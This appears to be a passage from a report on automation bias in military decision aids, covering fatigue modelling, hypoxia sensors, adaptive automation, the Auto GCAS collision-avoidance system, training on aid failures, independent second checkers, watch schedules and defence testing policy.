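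It is less clear whether more automation also makes people accept more wrong advice. Five of 14 students with the most automated aid accepted the first wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven of 14 with the other two aids, which is no real difference. But Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that made recommendations.

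Manzey and colleagues favour a middle level of automation, in which the aid recommends actions and the person carries them out. This keeps the person in practice but is somewhat slower, and an exhausted operator may need the extra speed. A unit could instead use a more automated mode and have crews work by hand for part of each watch, preferably while they are still fresh.

A short compulsory delay might help in either case. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey's group also describes, the most automated aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the user vetoed it. Its users spent longer checking than users of a less automated aid, perhaps because confirming quickly gained them nothing. However, the two groups faced different time pressure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay. A delay would also be practical only when there is time for it, as for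 an intelligence analyst with an afternoon but not a crew with nine seconds.

### Predicting fatigue from sleep

Commanders can't reliably tell how impaired their people are by asking them. The SAFTE model (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which Steven Hursh and colleagues developed for the US military, estimates impairment from recent sleep. A wrist sensor records movement, and software infers sleep from long still periods. The model treats rest as a reservoir of 2,880 units that loses half a unit for every minute awake and refills during sleep. It then adjusts for time of day and for grogginess just after waking, and scores "effectiveness" out of 100.

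Someone who gets up fully rested at 8 a.m. has used 600 units by 4 a.m. the next day, which leaves 79 per cent of the reservoir. The effect of the body clock at that hour lowers the score by roughly another ten points, to about 69. A commander could use these scores to decide who should stand the next watch, or when to add a second person.

In a study of American railways, Hursh's group found that accidents caused by human error became more likely as the crew's predicted score fell. That supports using the model to plan shifts, but it is weaker support for using it to predict automation bias. The Berlin students had kept exactly these hours when their night session began, so their predicted score would have been about 69, yet only one of 16 followed the wrong diagnosis. A supervisor who used the score to decide whose approvals to distrust would have distrusted the more careful group.

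The model also describes an average person, but the microsleep experiment found large differences between people who had been awake for the same time. The model does not account for altitude or cold, and a wrist sensor can wrongly record a sentry who is lying still as asleep.

### Detecting low oxygen

Hypoxia would be a better target for sensors, because people often fail to notice it. A pulse oximeter clipped to a finger measures blood oxygen directly, but it can give poor readings when fingers are cold and have little blood flow. Stephens and colleagues also looked for signs of hypoxia in the heart, lungs and brain. In pilots breathing air equivalent to that at 15,000 feet, the relation between heartbeat and breathing changed, and brain waves of about 15 to 18 cycles a second grew weaker at 13 of 16 places on the scalp. The researchers hope to feed such signals to future cockpit automation.

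The heart and breathing result is less certain than its statistics make it look. The test had 361 degrees of freedom although there were only 57 pilots, so it appears to have treated repeated measurements of the same pilot as independent. A difference between averages also does not show that a device could detect hypoxia in an individual pilot. The pilots' performance had not measurably declined, so an alarm at this point might give useful early warning or might interrupt people who were coping.

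### Aids that adapt to the user

Adaptive automation uses signals like these to change what the aid does. When the sensors suggest that an operator is struggling, the software might open the supporting data automatically, hold back minor alerts or take over a secondary task. The NASA work is a step towards this, and Shaw recommends it for mountain headquarters. Some evidence suggests that it can help. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell reported that people running simulated drones did better when they got help at moments their brain and body signals showed overload than when they got it at random. This was a laboratory study of mental overload, and it did not test the effects of exhaustion or low oxygen.

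Letting the aid make more of the decisions relieves a tired person, but it also makes them less likely to catch a wrong recommendation and less ready to take over. Making recommendations quicker to check seems safer, because it helps whether the aid is right or wrong.

False alarms are a serious objection to software that rearranges an operator's controls when a sensor detects impairment. Suppose an operator is impaired in 50 of 1,000 ten-minute periods, and the sensor detects 90 per cent of these but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. It will give 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the changes it triggers will be unnecessary. Each change also gives the operator a new arrangement to understand, possibly at a bad moment. Sailors on the USS John S. McCain lost track of which console had the steering even though no software had rearranged their controls.

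Soldiers may also object to the monitoring, because records of heartbeat, sleep and brain activity could affect a career or a disciplinary case. People who fear this will find ways to take the sensor off. Keeping the data on the device and deleting it at the end of each watch would ease the fear, but investigators need that data to work out whether fatigue contributed to a mistake.

### When the pilot cannot act

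A better display cannot help an unconscious pilot. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, and an aircraft in a dive may hit the ground before they recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in that case. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), pilots can override the system but don't need to activate it.

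The US Air Force has flown the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on F-16s since 2014. In 2016 it saved an unconscious pilot, which *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes as the fourth confirmed save. By 2020 the system had saved ten pilots and nine aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gives the latest count as at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to fit the system to its own F-16s.

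These figures come from the system's makers and users, and counting a "save" means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder when the pilot was only distracted. Still, the test record is strong. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate is very probably below one in 550.

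Automatic ground collision avoidance addresses a common type of accident. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, a developer of the system, estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. A test squadron pilot and a photographer died in such a crash in 2001, and the squadron's later commander, quoted by Air Force Reserve Command, says an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

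The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works so well partly because it has the narrow task of keeping aircraft from hitting the ground. The same team developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions. Pilots don't want to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS doesn't need information about their intentions, and the terrain is fixed and mapped. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, while failing to pull up when necessary means the loss of an aircraft and a life.

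The record of Auto GCAS supports letting a machine act for an incapacitated person when the danger is certain, the right action is always the same and a mistake does little harm. It is poor evidence for automating a decision to attack, because a weapon that fires unless someone stops it meets none of these conditions. Whether a track is hostile depends on facts that no map contains, and a mistaken launch can kill everyone aboard an airliner.

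### Training on the aid's failures

People are much more likely to notice an aid's failures if they have already seen it fail than if they have only been warned that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on AutoCAMS and warned all of them that the aid might make mistakes. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. When it first missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of those who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen it miss faults in training.

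At the second miss, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned group had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. It is much safer to learn this in a simulator than in a gun battery.

The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion study in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. Training therefore has to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

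In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, two of 44 students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed a later wrong one, compared with nine of 44 who had not. The probability of so large a gap by chance is about 0.05 (Fisher's exact test), so the benefit of seeing an early error is likely but not certain. The drawback seems modest. Trust fell sharply after the early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these students checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and did not take measurably longer.

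*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, is more pessimistic, stating that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still made errors. The students all took the test soon after training, and nobody seems to have checked whether the habit lasts for months or through a sleepless night.

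TADMUS researchers also developed stress exposure training, in which people learn how stress affects them, practise ways of coping and then do the job under gradually rising pressure. A sensible next step would be to add a faulty decision aid to this training, so that soldiers encounter its mistakes at night, in gloves and with cold hands. *Training is more important than technology (for performance in the cold)* (2023), an introduction to a NATO-sponsored symposium, argues that training matters most for soldiers in the cold, but it covers survival and general performance, not decision aids.

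### A second person and a better watch

A rested colleague can catch errors that a tired operator misses, but only by checking independently. Suppose an operator lets 30 of 100 wrong recommendations through. A second checker who examines every case independently and catches 70 per cent of the remaining errors would reduce this to nine. If the checker trusts the operator's approval and properly examines only a third of the cases, 23 errors will remain. In Skitka's study, pairs who shared a task did no better than people working alone.

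The second checker should therefore see the raw data before the machine's advice or the first person's answer. The checker could be a staff officer at sea level who reviews targets over a radio link, provided the link works and there is time to wait. This requires an additional trained person for every watch, which is hard to justify to a military that bought the software to reduce staffing.

Watch schedules affect everyone's alertness at once. When sailors stand watch for five hours and then have ten off, the cycle lasts 15 hours. A sailor who starts at 8 a.m. on Monday starts again at 11 p.m., then at 2 p.m. on Tuesday and at 5 a.m. on Wednesday, so the body clock never settles. With three hours on and nine off, a sailor works at the same two times every day and can sleep at a regular time. After the collisions of 2017, the US Navy's surface fleet moved towards schedules built around a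 24-hour day. The three-and-nine pattern needs four teams where five-and-ten needs three, so a short-handed ship may not have enough sailors for it.

Some decisions can be made before anyone gets cold. Staff in a warm headquarters can agree that nobody approves a building as a target based on images more than a month old, or that crews ignore the software's labels when the radar reports a fault. The person on the ridge then has to remember or look up a rule, which is easier than working out how far to trust the machine. A crew with nine seconds to decide may only be able to exercise judgement in advance.

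Rules set in advance can also lock in a mistake. The Patriot crews had learned to engage early and trust the system, which was also a decision made in advance. Sleep loss makes people worse at abandoning a plan when circumstances change, so a good rule should include a condition that cancels it, such as a track that has followed an airline route for five minutes.

### What armed forces require

The main published policies do not seem to require developers to test decision aids on people who are cold, short of oxygen or sleep-deprived. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It does not specify the operators' physical state, and because it covers weapons, it may not apply to a tool that only summarises intelligence. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call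 for testing within each system's defined uses. Britain's 2024 rules on dependable AI in defence (JSP 936) likewise set general duties on safety and human oversight.

A careful tester would read "realistic" to include a night without sleep, but managers of a programme that is late and over budget have an incentive to test rested people in a warm room. A specific rule would be harder to avoid. Before an aid goes to a mountain or Arctic unit, trained users would have to test it in the clothing they will wear, during the hours they will work and at the altitude they will face. The test would include some wrong recommendations, and a rested group would do the same task for comparison.

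Such trials are slow and need medical supervision. Specialist operators are also scarce, as the Navy's sonar researchers found when they could not fit in one more session. Software that changes every few weeks can't go through a full trial each time. Developers could run a full trial only when an update changes what the user sees or how often the aid is wrong, and a smaller trial for other updates.
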